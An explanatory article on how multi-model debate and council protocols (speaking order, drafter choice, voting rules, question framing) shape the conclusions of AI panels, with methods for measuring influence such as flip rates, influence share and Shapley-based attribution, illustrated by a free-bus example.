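# How multi-model debate and deliberation setups affect which conclusions AI models reach

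## What a panel of models is and where its conclusion can be shaped

A panel of models is a group of AI participants that answer the same question and produce one joint conclusion. The participants are usually large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The organiser, who sets up the panel, also chooses its protocol: the order in which participants respond, what each can see, which of them drafts the joint text, and how the group settles on a conclusion. Organisers have used panels for medical cases, legal questions, moral dilemmas and research plans, often hoping that several models will catch mistakes that one would miss.

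When a panel ends in agreement, the organiser knows only that the models reached one text through one process. The same models might have endorsed a different text with another drafter, speaking order or wording of the question. Until someone has tested this, it is risky to report the panel's conclusion as what "the models" think.

### One question, three models

Suppose a city government asks three models from three developers, P, Q and R, whether it should make its buses free. The answer depends on priorities as well as facts about ridership and cost. Sensible people disagree about it, and there is no answer key to check the models' answers against.

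The organiser chooses the three models and writes the question before any model runs. "Should the city make its buses free?" focuses on free fares, while "How should the city spend an extra 20 million on its buses?" makes them one option among several. These questions differ in framing, which is the wording of the question, roles and instructions as distinct from the facts supplied. Framing also includes instructions on how to treat the other participants. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate set-ups for legal reasoning, uses a default prompt that tells participants to weigh earlier arguments neutrally. Telling the same models to look for weaknesses instead would create a different panel.

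Each model now writes its independent answer, the one it gives before seeing any other participant's. P wants free buses for everyone, Q would rather spend the money on more frequent service, and R wants free travel for low-income residents only. The organiser decides here whether all three receive identical input, what format they answer in, and how many times to ask each model. Asking more than once can matter because models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer differently on a second run. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same eye-disease case in parallel and required each to give a diagnosis, four alternatives and five options for further tests and treatment. These answers are worth storing because they are needed to calculate an influence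 share, the percentage of settled disagreements in which a given side's answer won.

The participants then exchange answers. They may see only the verdicts or the full reasoning, with or without the names of the models that wrote them. Misaghi and colleagues replaced the names with letters and had every model review and rank all four answers, including its own. An organiser can also limit which answers each participant sees. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a variant in which each participant sees only the answer of the participant just before it. If the buses panel ran in the order P, R, Q, then Q would receive only the parts of P's case for free fares that R had repeated.

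After reading, each model keeps or revises its position. A flip is a change from a model's independent answer to a different later answer. Suppose P flips to R's proposal and Q keeps its position. Whether the debate continues depends on the number of rounds and the stopping rule. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debate moral dilemmas until they reach consensus or complete four rounds. Stopping at the first consensus favors that consensus, because a panel that agrees in round two has no third round in which a participant might have changed back.

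Someone has to write the joint text. The drafter may be one of the participants or an outside model, and may write from its own view or merge the others' answers. Software and papers also use the names secretary, chairman, coordinator, mediator and synthesizer for this role. The organiser picks the drafter and decides what it reads. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) writes the arrangement out as two functions. For a task $X_i$ with three independent candidate answers $C_i$, an analyst $A$ produces written notes $Z_i$, and a writer $W$ produces the final answer $Y_i$ from those notes:

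$$Z_i = A(X_i, C_i), \qquad Y_i = W(X_i, Z_i).$$

The second function does not include the candidates $C_i$, so the writer never receives them. Anything the analyst leaves out can reach the final answer only if the writer generates it independently. The analyst and the writer are separate calls to the same model, Grok 4.6.

In the bus example, P might write, "The city should move towards free buses, starting with low-income residents." Q might write, "The city should run more buses first, then cut fares for low-income residents as money allows." All three models could plausibly approve either text, since each offers something to every side. But the city would start by planning for lost fare income if it received P's text, and by ordering vehicles if it received Q's.

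At the endorsement stage, the other participants become endorsers, who approve, reject or amend a text that another participant wrote. The organiser decides whether they may amend it, whether they see a rival draft next to it, how many must approve, and what happens if they refuse. *L-MAD* requires unanimity at first and falls back on a supermajority at the turn limit, to avoid deadlock. With three participants and a two-thirds threshold, P and R could adopt their text over Q's objection. When an endorser sees only one draft, its approval means that it finds the text acceptable, but doesn't show whether it would have preferred another.

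The last step, reporting the conclusion, can also shape it. The same run can be reported as "three AI models recommend free buses for low-income residents" or as "two of three models recommend free buses for low-income residents, while one would spend the money on more frequent service."

The buses panel has three participants, which allows six speaking orders and three choices of drafter from within the panel, or eighteen versions. Using two wordings of the question doubles that to thirty-six, even without varying the number of rounds or the approval threshold, and an organiser who runs the panel once sees the result of only one version.

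### Four forms of protocol

Most protocols use one of four forms or combine several.

**Voting without discussion** keeps the participants from arguing with each other. In the simplest case the organiser counts matching independent answers. Open questions rarely produce exact matches, so participants may instead see a list of candidate answers and vote on it. No participant can talk another round, which leaves the organiser's influence in the list of options and the counting rule. That is still a lot of influence. The software framework in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, MALLM, offers several rules, among them cumulative voting, where each participant spreads up to 25 points over the answers, and approval voting, where it lists every answer it approves of. If the participants still have no decision when they exceed the round limit, the framework uses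 the first participant's solution. Suppose the three models hold these opinions about the buses:

| Model | First choice | Points out of 25 | Approves of |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Free for all | Free for all 18, free for low-income residents 7 | Both |
| Q | More frequent buses | More frequent buses 18, free for low-income residents 7 | Both |
| R | Free for low-income residents | Free for low-income residents 13, free for all 12 | Both |

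The panel's conclusion depends on the voting rule, even when the models' views stay the same. Cumulative voting selects free buses for all, with 30 points against 27 and 18. Approval voting selects free travel for low-income residents, which all three models approve of. Counting first choices produces a three-way tie, and if the tie lasts to the round limit and Q happens to be first in the list, the panel's conclusion is more frequent buses.

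A single model can also decide the panel's conclusion. In the "blind ranking" protocol of *DeliberationBench* (2026), five small models write drafts, and the organiser shuffles them to hide their origin. GPT-4o-mini, which is also one of the five models, then ranks the drafts and so picks the winner.

In **simultaneous debate**, all participants write at the same time, read what the others wrote, and write again. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) distinguishes cross-round designs, in which a participant sees only messages from earlier rounds, from within-round designs, in which it also sees messages from the current round. Simultaneous debate is cross-round, so nobody speaks first, but the organiser's software still sets the order in which the answers appear in the text each model reads. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, notes that parallel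 outputs can conflict or repeat each other, so someone has to reconcile them afterwards. In practice this often gives a drafter more work and more discretion.

**Debate in turns**, or round-robin debate, has the participants speak one after another. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, the $n$th model in a round sees the verdicts of the $n-1$ models before it. In the buses panel, P would answer first, Q would answer after reading P, and R would answer after reading both. Only P's answer would be independent, unless the organiser had collected answers from Q and R beforehand. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* lists fixed orders, random orders, and orders in which a coordinator, often another model, chooses the next speaker as the discussion develops. An order effect is a change in the conclusion that comes only from who speaks when, or from where an answer appears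 in the text a model reads.

In **draft-and-endorse**, one participant writes a text and the others approve, reject or amend it. MALLM has a similar consensus rule, which requires the next participant after each answer to agree or disagree with the previous statement. Endorsers may never have to state a position of their own, and a proposal that no drafter includes can enter only as an amendment, if the protocol allows amendments.

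Real panels mix these forms. The survey describes hybrids that alternate independent work with discussion. The more unusual "senate debate" in *DeliberationBench* assigns each of five drafts to a defender, runs opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments, and then lets a judge model, GPT-4o, choose. Each defender argues for the draft it receives, so its speeches are poor evidence of what it would have concluded alone.

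### Copies of one model and different models

An early and much-cited panel of this kind used copies of a single model. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du and colleagues (2023) had the copies answer separately, read all the other copies' answers, and revise at the same time, usually with three copies and two rounds. This is simultaneous debate in the terms above. A small side test paired ChatGPT with Bard, Google's chatbot of the time. The paper already describes its participants as "agreeable", meaning ready to adopt one another's answers. Those models are several generations old, but much of the later work still uses the procedure.

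A multi-model panel consists of different models, and a single-model panel consists of copies of one model, often with different roles. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of the same name for drafting research papers. The system begins with a debate between three personas: one pushes for practical relevance, one for rigorous and new mathematics, and one for a good story. In the cheapest configuration, a single-model run, all three are the same model under different instructions.

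Roles can produce real variety in what the copies write. But the copies share their training, and therefore their knowledge, gaps and habits of argument. They differ only in their instructions, what they have read so far and the randomness of the wording. Agreement among three copies is more like one respondent giving the same answer three times than three respondents agreeing. A single-model panel also cannot show whether one developer's model tends to pull another's towards its view. It can, however, isolate the effect of the protocol. If the panel keeps adopting the answer of the copy that speaks first, superior ability cannot be the reason.

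An organiser needs a multi-model panel to study questions about different models. Misaghi and colleagues built theirs on the hypothesis that models from different vendors, with different capabilities, expose reasoning errors that a single model might miss. That is plausible, but developers train on overlapping text, and different models can be wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer (correlated errors). A multi-model panel also makes it harder to tell why one participant prevailed. It may have had the better argument, a better position in the order, or a stronger tendency to keep its original answer.

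### Panels in current use

The best-known recent design is LLM Council, which Andrej Karpathy put online in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description of its three steps: the models answer, they review and rank each other's work, and a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response. According to VentureBeat, the default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Gemini 3 was the chairman, so Google supplied both a participant and the model that wrote the final response. The reviews are anonymous, and users can change the members by editing one line of the configuration.

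Karpathy wrote the program as a weekend project and said he would not support it, but others have used it. Misaghi and colleagues ran their ophthalmology panels on an adapted version of his code. As chairman of each of the three panels, they chose the member that ranked highest on LMSys Arena, a public leaderboard, on 9 February 2026. This sensible rule also gave the member with the best general reputation the final say in every case.

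Perplexity, an AI search company, released Model Council to paying customers in February 2026. Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models* explains that the user picks three models, each answers independently, and a built-in synthesiser produces a table of where they agree, where they differ and which points appear in only one answer. CIOL adds that the synthesiser resolves conflicts where it can. This splits the organiser's choices between the user, who picks the panel's members, and the company, which supplies the synthesiser. The user can still check the summary against each model's full answer.

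The paper-drafting system pAI/MSc has an optional stage called "counsel" for literature reviews, experiment design and manuscript writing. By default, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each work in a separate copy of the project without seeing the others' work. They then criticise one another's output over several rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 merges the strongest parts into one version. Users can change these defaults. Abdelmoneum and colleagues reject majority voting because they expect it to produce the blandest common answer. The merging model must address each disagreement and give a reason for its choice. This makes its decisions easier to inspect, but it also concentrates them in one model, which by default comes from the same developer as Claude Opus 4.6.

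LLM Council, Model Council and the counsel stage all send the merged text to the user or into the project without first asking the participants to approve it. A reader who assumes the panel agreed to the text is therefore relying on the drafter's account. Checking that account would require an extra step in which P, Q and R accept or refuse the text. To test whether the choice of drafter affected the result, a different model would have to merge the same three answers.

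## Measuring how much one model moves the others

When a second drafter merges the same answers into a different text, the drafter may be the cause, or the panel may simply have come out differently on a second run. To measure influence, the organiser has to find out how much movement occurs without it, and then compare runs that differ in one respect. This takes four steps:

1. Record each model's independent answer.
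2. Ask each model the same question again without showing it the others' answers.
3. Run the panel.
4. Change one thing, such as the drafter, and run the panel again.

The independent answers let an organiser distinguish persuasion from existing agreement. If P and R both end up recommending free travel for low-income residents, only their independent answers show whether P changed its view or held it all along. In a debate where models speak in turn, collecting these answers takes extra model calls. In *When Order Matters*, a study of speaking order, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) collected a standalone answer from every model and used these answers as the starting points.

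Models often change their answers without being persuaded, and asking a model again on its own helps separate these changes from those caused by other models. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On questions where the copies first disagreed, 36.98% of answers changed when a copy reconsidered alone. The rate was 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus, so an organiser has to measure it for each model in the panel.

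How often a model changes its answer also depends on the wording of the second request. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The second request should therefore use the panel's instruction, with only the other participants' answers removed. Models working alone should also get as many rounds as the debating models, as they did in *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026).

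The participants then read one another's output in the panel run. Comparing the results with those from step 2 shows the overall effect of this contact, but not which part of it mattered. The organiser should save every prompt, message, draft and vote, since later comparisons start from them.

Changing only one thing in step 4 rules out explanations that apply equally to both runs, such as an easy question or a participant with better knowledge. Reusing the stored independent answers helps, because new ones would be a second change. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* used the same stored answers for the analyst-and-writer arrangement and a single-call alternative. However, the two ran three days apart, and on 32 of the 100 tasks the provider returned a different model label for the single call. The analyst-and-writer arrangement scored 1.87 points higher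 out of 100 over all tasks, but 1.69 points lower on the 68 tasks with matching labels. The researchers chose that subset after the fact, and the labels can't be used to tell whether the underlying model changed. The reversal is still a good reason to alternate the two versions within the same hours and log the model name the provider returns.

### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of independent answers that later change. Let $a_i^{(0)}$ be the independent answer in case $i$, where a case is one model answering one question, and let $a_i^{(p)}$ be its answer in the panel. Over $N$ cases,

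$$F_{\text{panel}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[a_i^{(p)} \neq a_i^{(0)}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Step 2 gives the same quantity for models working alone, $F_{\text{alone}}$, and the corrected flip rate is the difference:

$$F_{\text{corrected}} = F_{\text{panel}} - F_{\text{alone}}.$$

When each copy of GPT-4o saw the other copies' answers to MMLU-Pro questions without their reasoning, 2,436 of 5,200 answers (46.85%) changed. Subtracting the 36.98% baseline leaves 9.87 percentage points. Without this correction, the other copies' influence would have looked almost five times as large.

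The corrected rate is a net figure, so it can hide changes in both directions. The counts of Hao and colleagues imply that 1,094 answers changed only when the copy saw the other answers, while 581 changed only when it reconsidered alone. The difference, 513, gives the corrected rate of 9.87%. In the 581 cases, seeing the other answers may have kept the copy from changing its own. Qwen3-Plus has a negative corrected rate because it changed 47.83% of its answers when it saw the others and 74.07% when it reconsidered alone. The panel still had a large influence on it, apparently mostly by keeping it from changing its answers.

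Debate can also change more than the chosen answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) separately reports stated disagreement, the chosen option, endorsement of the earlier position and the option's probability. In one test, the researchers forced a challenger to disagree, and the recipients switched options in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. A flip rate would have recorded almost none of the drop in Qwen3.8-27B's average endorsement of its earlier position, which fell from 6.76 to 5.54, more than twice the fall in the ordinary debate.

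### Separating kinds of stance change

A model that switches to another's answer might have made the same change without seeing it. To separate the two cases, Hao and colleagues took each model copy's first answer and asked for a second under three conditions: the copy saw no other answers, saw the other four copies' answers, or saw those answers with their reasoning. The conditions ran in parallel from the same saved first answer, so nothing a copy read in one could affect its answer in another.

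| Kind of response | Alone | Sees answers | Sees answers and reasoning | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changes | Any | Any | 1,923 |
| Strict conformity | Keeps | Adopts another copy's answer | Any | 960 |
| Reasoning-only peer adoption | Keeps | Keeps | Adopts another copy's answer | 487 |
| Stable | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | 1,687 |
| Other patterns | Keeps | Mixed | Mixed | 143 |

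The strict-conformity rate leaves out every case that changed when the copy worked alone:

$$\frac{N_{\text{strict}}}{N_{\text{stable alone}}} = \frac{960}{3{,}277} = 29.30\%.$$

This is much higher than the 9.87 points from subtraction because it doesn't offset moved answers with steadied ones. The name fits in one respect, because the copies saw no reasons in that condition and so can't have been persuaded by any. But a copy might sensibly treat four matching answers as evidence, and Hao and colleagues say their labels describe only patterns of response.

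The rate probably includes some changes that happened by chance. Each copy was tested alone only once, and a copy that kept its answer then might have changed it on another try. When the researchers sent GPT-4o identical first-round requests three times, 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same question disagreed. Repeating the test on the 3,277 apparently stable cases, again without showing the copies any other answers, would show how many change on their own and happen to match another copy's answer.

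The organiser also can't tell whether the panel gained just from knowing that a copy conformed. Of the 960 strict-conformity cases, 349 went from wrong to correct, 295 from correct to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Among the initially wrong copies that kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 49.2% had no correct answer among the other four to adopt. Majority voting over all 4,900 questions gave 77.35% accuracy whether the copies had reconsidered alone or read one another's full reasoning, although the exchange used 57% more tokens, the word fragments that models process. Hao and colleagues then tried to predict which copies would adopt another's answer, and prompted the fifth rated most likely to do so to stay independent. This reduced both harmful and helpful adoption and did not detectably improve accuracy.

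These results all come from one round among copies of one model, on questions with an answer key. The three-condition design would work just as well for P, Q and R, but the percentages may be different.

### Shifts in probability

A flip records only whether an answer crossed from one option to another. Repeating each request gives a finer measure. Suppose Q answers "yes" in two of ten runs alone and in nine of ten after reading P's "yes". Its probability of saying yes has risen by 0.7. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, define the shift for a reader $\alpha$, a speaker $\beta$ and an answer $y$ as

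$$\Delta^{y}_{\alpha|\beta}(i) = p^{y}_{\alpha|\beta}(i) - p^{y}_{\alpha}(i),$$

where the last term is how often the reader gives $y$ alone and the term before it is how often it does so after reading the speaker. They ran every request ten times, on seven open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download), and then swapped reader and speaker on the same items. The swap separates susceptibility, how far a model moves as a reader, from persuasiveness, how far it moves others as a speaker. Susceptibility varied more between models, with a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.10. An organiser who sees P win many disagreements should therefore consider that Q may be easy to move.

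Some models favored their own answer more strongly after reading a contrary one. Laustsen and colleagues call this backfiring and count it separately, because positive and negative shifts would otherwise cancel. In a sarcasm-detection task, Llama 3.3 70B moved Qwen 2.5 72B by only 0.13 on the scale from 0 to 1, but when Qwen moved away from Llama's answer, it moved by 0.58 on average.

Two of their results bear on step 2. First, models that answered consistently alone tended to be more susceptible, so a low unprompted flip rate is no reason to skip the panel run. Second, Qwen's score in the same pairing rose from 0.13 to 0.76 when its own first answer was removed from the prompt. A comparison in which the model sees its earlier answer in only one run would therefore mix the effect of seeing that answer with the influence of other models.

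The study covers a single exchange with two possible labels and used compressed versions of the models. Most of its influence scores exceed 0.5, which seems inconsistent with the rare changes reported in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* However, the scores cover only cases where the two models disagreed, and the two studies used different models and tasks, so neither result is a usable default for a new panel.

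For debates over several rounds, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which researchers first developed for opinion change among people. In its usual form, a participant's next opinion $x_i$ is a weighted average of its first opinion and everyone's current ones:

$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\,x_i(0) + (1-s_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

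Here $s_i$ is participant $i$'s stubbornness and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to participant $j$. Fitting the formula to a transcript estimates both. Bause and colleagues found that the values depend on the input, so P's weight on transport questions may be a poor guide to its weight on medical ones.

### Influence share

Influence share measures who prevails in the joint conclusion. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the independent answers of two sides and $a_F$ the panel's final answer. For side A,

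$$I_A = \frac{\#\{a_A \neq a_B \text{ and } a_F = a_A\}}{\#\{a_A \neq a_B \text{ and } a_F \in \{a_A, a_B\}\}},$$

where $\#$ counts questions. The two sides' shares add up to 100%. Xu and colleagues, whose definition this is, could use around 45% of their questions, since the rest fell under one of two exclusions.

The measure excludes questions on which both sides initially agree, because the outcome can't favour either side. It therefore doesn't count cases where a drafter talks the panel out of a shared answer. It also excludes questions that end in a third answer. If P wants free buses for all, Q wants more frequent buses, and the two settle on free travel for low-income residents, neither has won, though P may have done most to shape the compromise. Xu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. With open questions, where compromises are easy to write, this exclusion could remove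 many of the most interesting cases, so the organiser should report the number of excluded questions next to the share. A separate measure, stance entropy, describes how widely the positions are spread.

A single influence share can also reflect several causes. Model A may win 70% of its disagreements with model B because it writes the draft, because it knows more, or because B tends to abandon its answers unprompted. A share of 50% isn't necessarily neutral either, particularly if one side has two participants. The change in the share between two matched runs is easier to interpret.

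### An invented example with two drafters

In an invented example, an organiser puts 200 questions to a panel of models A and B, once with A as drafter and once with B. Answering independently, A and B agree on 95 questions. Another 25 end, in at least one run, in an answer that neither model gave independently. On the remaining 80, the models disagree at first and each run ends in either A's answer or B's.

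| | A wins when B drafts | B wins when B drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A wins when A drafts** | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| **B wins when A drafts** | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | 36 | 44 | 80 |

A's influence share is 60/80, or 75%, when A drafts and 36/80, or 45%, when B drafts. The drafter effect is the difference, 30 percentage points. Only the questions that changed hands contribute to it:

$$\frac{28 - 4}{80} = 0.30.$$

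A averages 60% over the two runs, which is its advantage when the drafting role is shared equally. That figure rises by 15 points when A drafts and falls by the same amount when it doesn't.

Could chance have produced the difference? The 48 questions with the same winner in both runs say nothing about the drafter, so the test uses the other 32. If the choice of drafter made no difference, each of these would be as likely to favour A's drafting as B's, and the organiser would expect a split near 16 to 16. The observed split is 28 to 4. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

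$$2 \times \frac{\binom{32}{0}+\binom{32}{1}+\binom{32}{2}+\binom{32}{3}+\binom{32}{4}}{2^{32}} \approx 0.00002,$$

or about one in 52,000. This is a sign test, which counts how many cases moved each way and ignores how far. Xu and colleagues include one among the tests in their own paired comparisons.

Run-to-run variation changes the winner on some questions without favouring either direction, so it can't easily explain a split of 28 to 4. But if the organiser ran the A-drafts version twice and 10 questions changed winner, ordinary variation would account for a good part of the 32 changes between drafters.

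The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. With $b = 28$, $c = 4$ and $n = 80$, the usual approximation for the standard error of a paired difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{32 - 7.2}}{80} \approx 0.062,$$

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 42 points. Both calculations treat the questions as independent. Ten rewordings of the bus question would count as ten pieces of evidence while supplying little more than one. If the organiser collects several answers per question, the interval should come from resampling whole questions, as Hao and colleagues and Batra and colleagues do.

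### Rotating three models through the drafting role

With P, Q and R in the panel, each question needs three drafting runs from the same stored answers. The answers also have to appear in some order in the drafter's prompt. If each drafter always saw its own answer first, the organiser could not tell the effect of drafting from the effect of position. Dividing the questions at random into three equal groups solves this:

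| Questions | P drafts, reading | Q drafts, reading | R drafts, reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | P, Q, R | Q, R, P | R, P, Q |
| Group 2 | Q, R, P | R, P, Q | P, Q, R |
| Group 3 | R, P, Q | P, Q, R | Q, R, P |

Every model drafts an answer to every question, and each model's answer appears first, second and third equally often across the groups. This arrangement, called a Latin square, uses three of the six possible orders, and in two of those three Q's answer comes directly after P's. An organiser who suspects that neighbouring answers affect each other should use all six.

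Hao and colleagues used similar balancing in a test on 250 questions. They wrote the other participants' four answers themselves, varied how many were correct, and rotated them through the available positions in almost equal numbers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5.6% when none of the four answers was correct to 89.2% when three were. The balancing makes position an unlikely explanation for this increase.

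For each model $i$, the drafter effect compares its share of wins when it drafts with its average share when the other two do. Writing $I_{i|d}$ for the share that $i$ wins when $d$ drafts,

$$D_i = I_{i|i} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I_{i|j} + I_{i|k}\right).$$

If P wins 50% of settled disagreements when it drafts, 32% when Q drafts and 28% when R drafts (figures again invented), $D_P$ is 20 points. For a fair comparison, all three shares should come from the same questions. When two models start with the same answer, the organiser can count them as one side or analyse those questions separately.

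An organiser who has only the bus question can still rotate the drafter, but needs to repeat the run with each one. If the true rate of a conclusion is one half, the standard error over ten runs is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/10}$, or about 16 percentage points. Three runs per drafter would show little more than whether the conclusion is fragile.

### Tracing an open text to its participants

Influence share needs answers that can match. For a joint text of several pages, the organiser can divide the text into passages that each make one claim and look for each claim in the independent answers. The share traceable to participant $i$ is

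$$T_i = \frac{\text{passages whose claim appears only in } i\text{'s independent answer}}{\text{all passages in the joint text}}.$$

Claims that several participants made and claims that none made each need a separate category. The share of each participant's unique claims that the drafter kept is also useful. If the drafter kept six of P's twelve unique claims and three of Q's four, P contributed more claims to the text, but the drafter kept a larger share of Q's.

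*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* measures how often points from several models' answers appear in the final merged text. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate answers, and a separate judge model checked every answer against lists of desirable points. The final text covered 99.1% of the points that all three candidates had made, 85.7% of those that two had made, 51.1% of those that only one had made, and 2.3% of those that none had made. These figures don't establish why coverage rose with the number of candidates making a point, because points that occur to three models may also occur to the writer without their help, and the study never rotated the writer or changed the order of the candidates.

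Software can search for matching passages automatically by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating how closely two lists align. High similarity is weak evidence that one model influenced another, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another anyway. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that were written separately for the same prompt and expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, a threshold that earlier work had treated as a sign of convergence. Answers to unrelated prompts typically scored about 0.11, which is far too low a baseline for detecting influence.

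Two models can give the same idea without seeing each other's answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, but the problem is general. If P's answer and R's draft both compare time to a river, R may have taken the metaphor from P or produced it unaided. An answer R wrote without seeing P's helps show which happened, as does comparing the joint text with answers from models that never saw the panel.

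A more direct test removes one participant's answer from the drafter's input. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) applies this to research ideas that a model generates from a set of papers. The method keeps the finished text fixed, removes one paper at a time, and recalculates how probable each next word was. Applied to a panel, it would compare

$$p(\text{next word} \mid \text{question, all answers, text so far})$$

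with the same probability after removing Q's answer. If a passage becomes much less likely, the drafter was relying on Q there. The calculation needs access to the drafter's word probabilities. Without them, the organiser can rerun the drafter several times with and without Q's answer and count how often the claim appears.

### Replaying one step and sharing out credit

Rotation tests a role over many questions, but sometimes the organiser wants to know which moment decided a particular run, such as P's opening argument or Q's draft. Models are unreliable at identifying that moment from the transcript. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% for model judges asked to identify the step that caused a failure.

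Shah's method instead restores the exact state before a step, has the same model take that step again, and reruns everything after it. Repeating this many times shows how often the original outcome returns. The method can also force a particular action, such as a prepared draft, or switch to another model from that point onward.

Early steps tend to look important in such a test because rerunning from one also regenerates the steps after it. When the organiser resamples P's opening, for example, the later draft changes too, so the outcome will vary even if the draft alone decides it. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome.

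The point-of-commitment rule selects one step, which is misleading when two were needed. Suppose the panel recommended free buses for everyone because P opened with a strong case and Q's draft took it up. The recommendation requires both events, and each would recur 30% of the time, independently of the other. Rerunning from the opening leaves a probability of $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, an apparent effect of 0.91. Rerunning only the draft leaves 0.30, an apparent effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the total probability of 1, and the opening appears to have the larger effect although both steps were equally necessary. The rule would select only the draft.

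Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit without counting it twice. Let $v(C)$ be the probability of the outcome when the steps in set $C$ stay as they were and the method resamples all the others. In a run of $n$ steps, step $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\Big).$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders in which the method could fix the steps, and $B_\pi$ is the set of steps that come before $i$ in $\pi$. The method fixes the steps one at a time, records how much each one adds, and averages each step's gains over all the orders. In the bus example, fixing the opening first raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.30, a gain of 0.21, and fixing it second raises the probability from 0.30 to 1, a gain of 0.70. The average is 0.455. The draft gets the same value, so the two steps together account for the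 full increase of 0.91.

Shah tested the method on an artificial process in which two steps jointly caused the outcome, also with a total of 0.91. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two causes and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The method has passed only tests like this, where the answers are known, and Shah designed it for single agents that use tools, so its behaviour on a real panel is unknown.

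The same formula can divide credit among participants, with $v(C)$ measuring the outcome of a panel that contains only the participants in $C$. It can credit both P and R when they make the same argument and that argument decides the result, even though removing only one of them may change nothing. But three participants already require eight combinations, each run several times, and every added participant doubles the number of combinations. Removing Q also changes the conversation, since R no longer has Q's objections to answer.

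*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids the reruns by working from one transcript. A model labels each piece of content as new, carried over, or derived from earlier content, and traces the final claims back through these links. The method then calculates Shapley values from the links. If Q's evidence was enough to support a claim, P gets no credit for being on a longer route to it. On a medical question-answering system with three agents, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than running every combination, and its rankings largely agreed with those from the exhaustive runs (a rank correlation of 0.814).

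The savings depend on a model judging the links correctly, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that a transcript has one true set of links. Different judges drew different links, though the resulting credit was similar. It's also impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether R would have raised P's argument anyway. That requires R's independent answer or a rerun without P.

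## How the question, the roles and the moderator are worded

The organiser influences every participant before the discussion begins. The question sets out the options, what happens by default and what counts as an answer. The organiser may also assign a participant a role, or persona, such as an economist or a sceptic. If a moderator model steers the exchange, the organiser may instruct it to seek agreement, look for flaws or stay neutral.

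Suppose the organiser asks the bus panel "Should the city make its buses free?", casts Q as a transport planner and tells a moderator to find common ground. If the panel recommends free travel for low-income residents, any of these choices could be the reason. The question centred on fares, the role may have changed how firmly Q insisted on frequent service, and the moderator was told to seek a compromise.

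*Framing Matters* (2026) notes that work on language models often mixes framing up with persuasion or factual changes. The bus example has the same problem, because "How should the city spend an extra 20 million on its buses?" mentions a budget and the first question doesn't. A strict comparison would include the 20 million in both questions.

### The wording of the question

Models working alone can be very sensitive to wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on a vote in which their own interest could conflict with the group's. Each model answered two logically equivalent versions 20 times. Models chose option B in 4.3% of answers to the version that stressed the risk to the individual and 68.8% of answers to the version that stressed cooperation. Because so many models were tested, the result is solid for this pair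 of wordings, but another pair might produce a much smaller gap.

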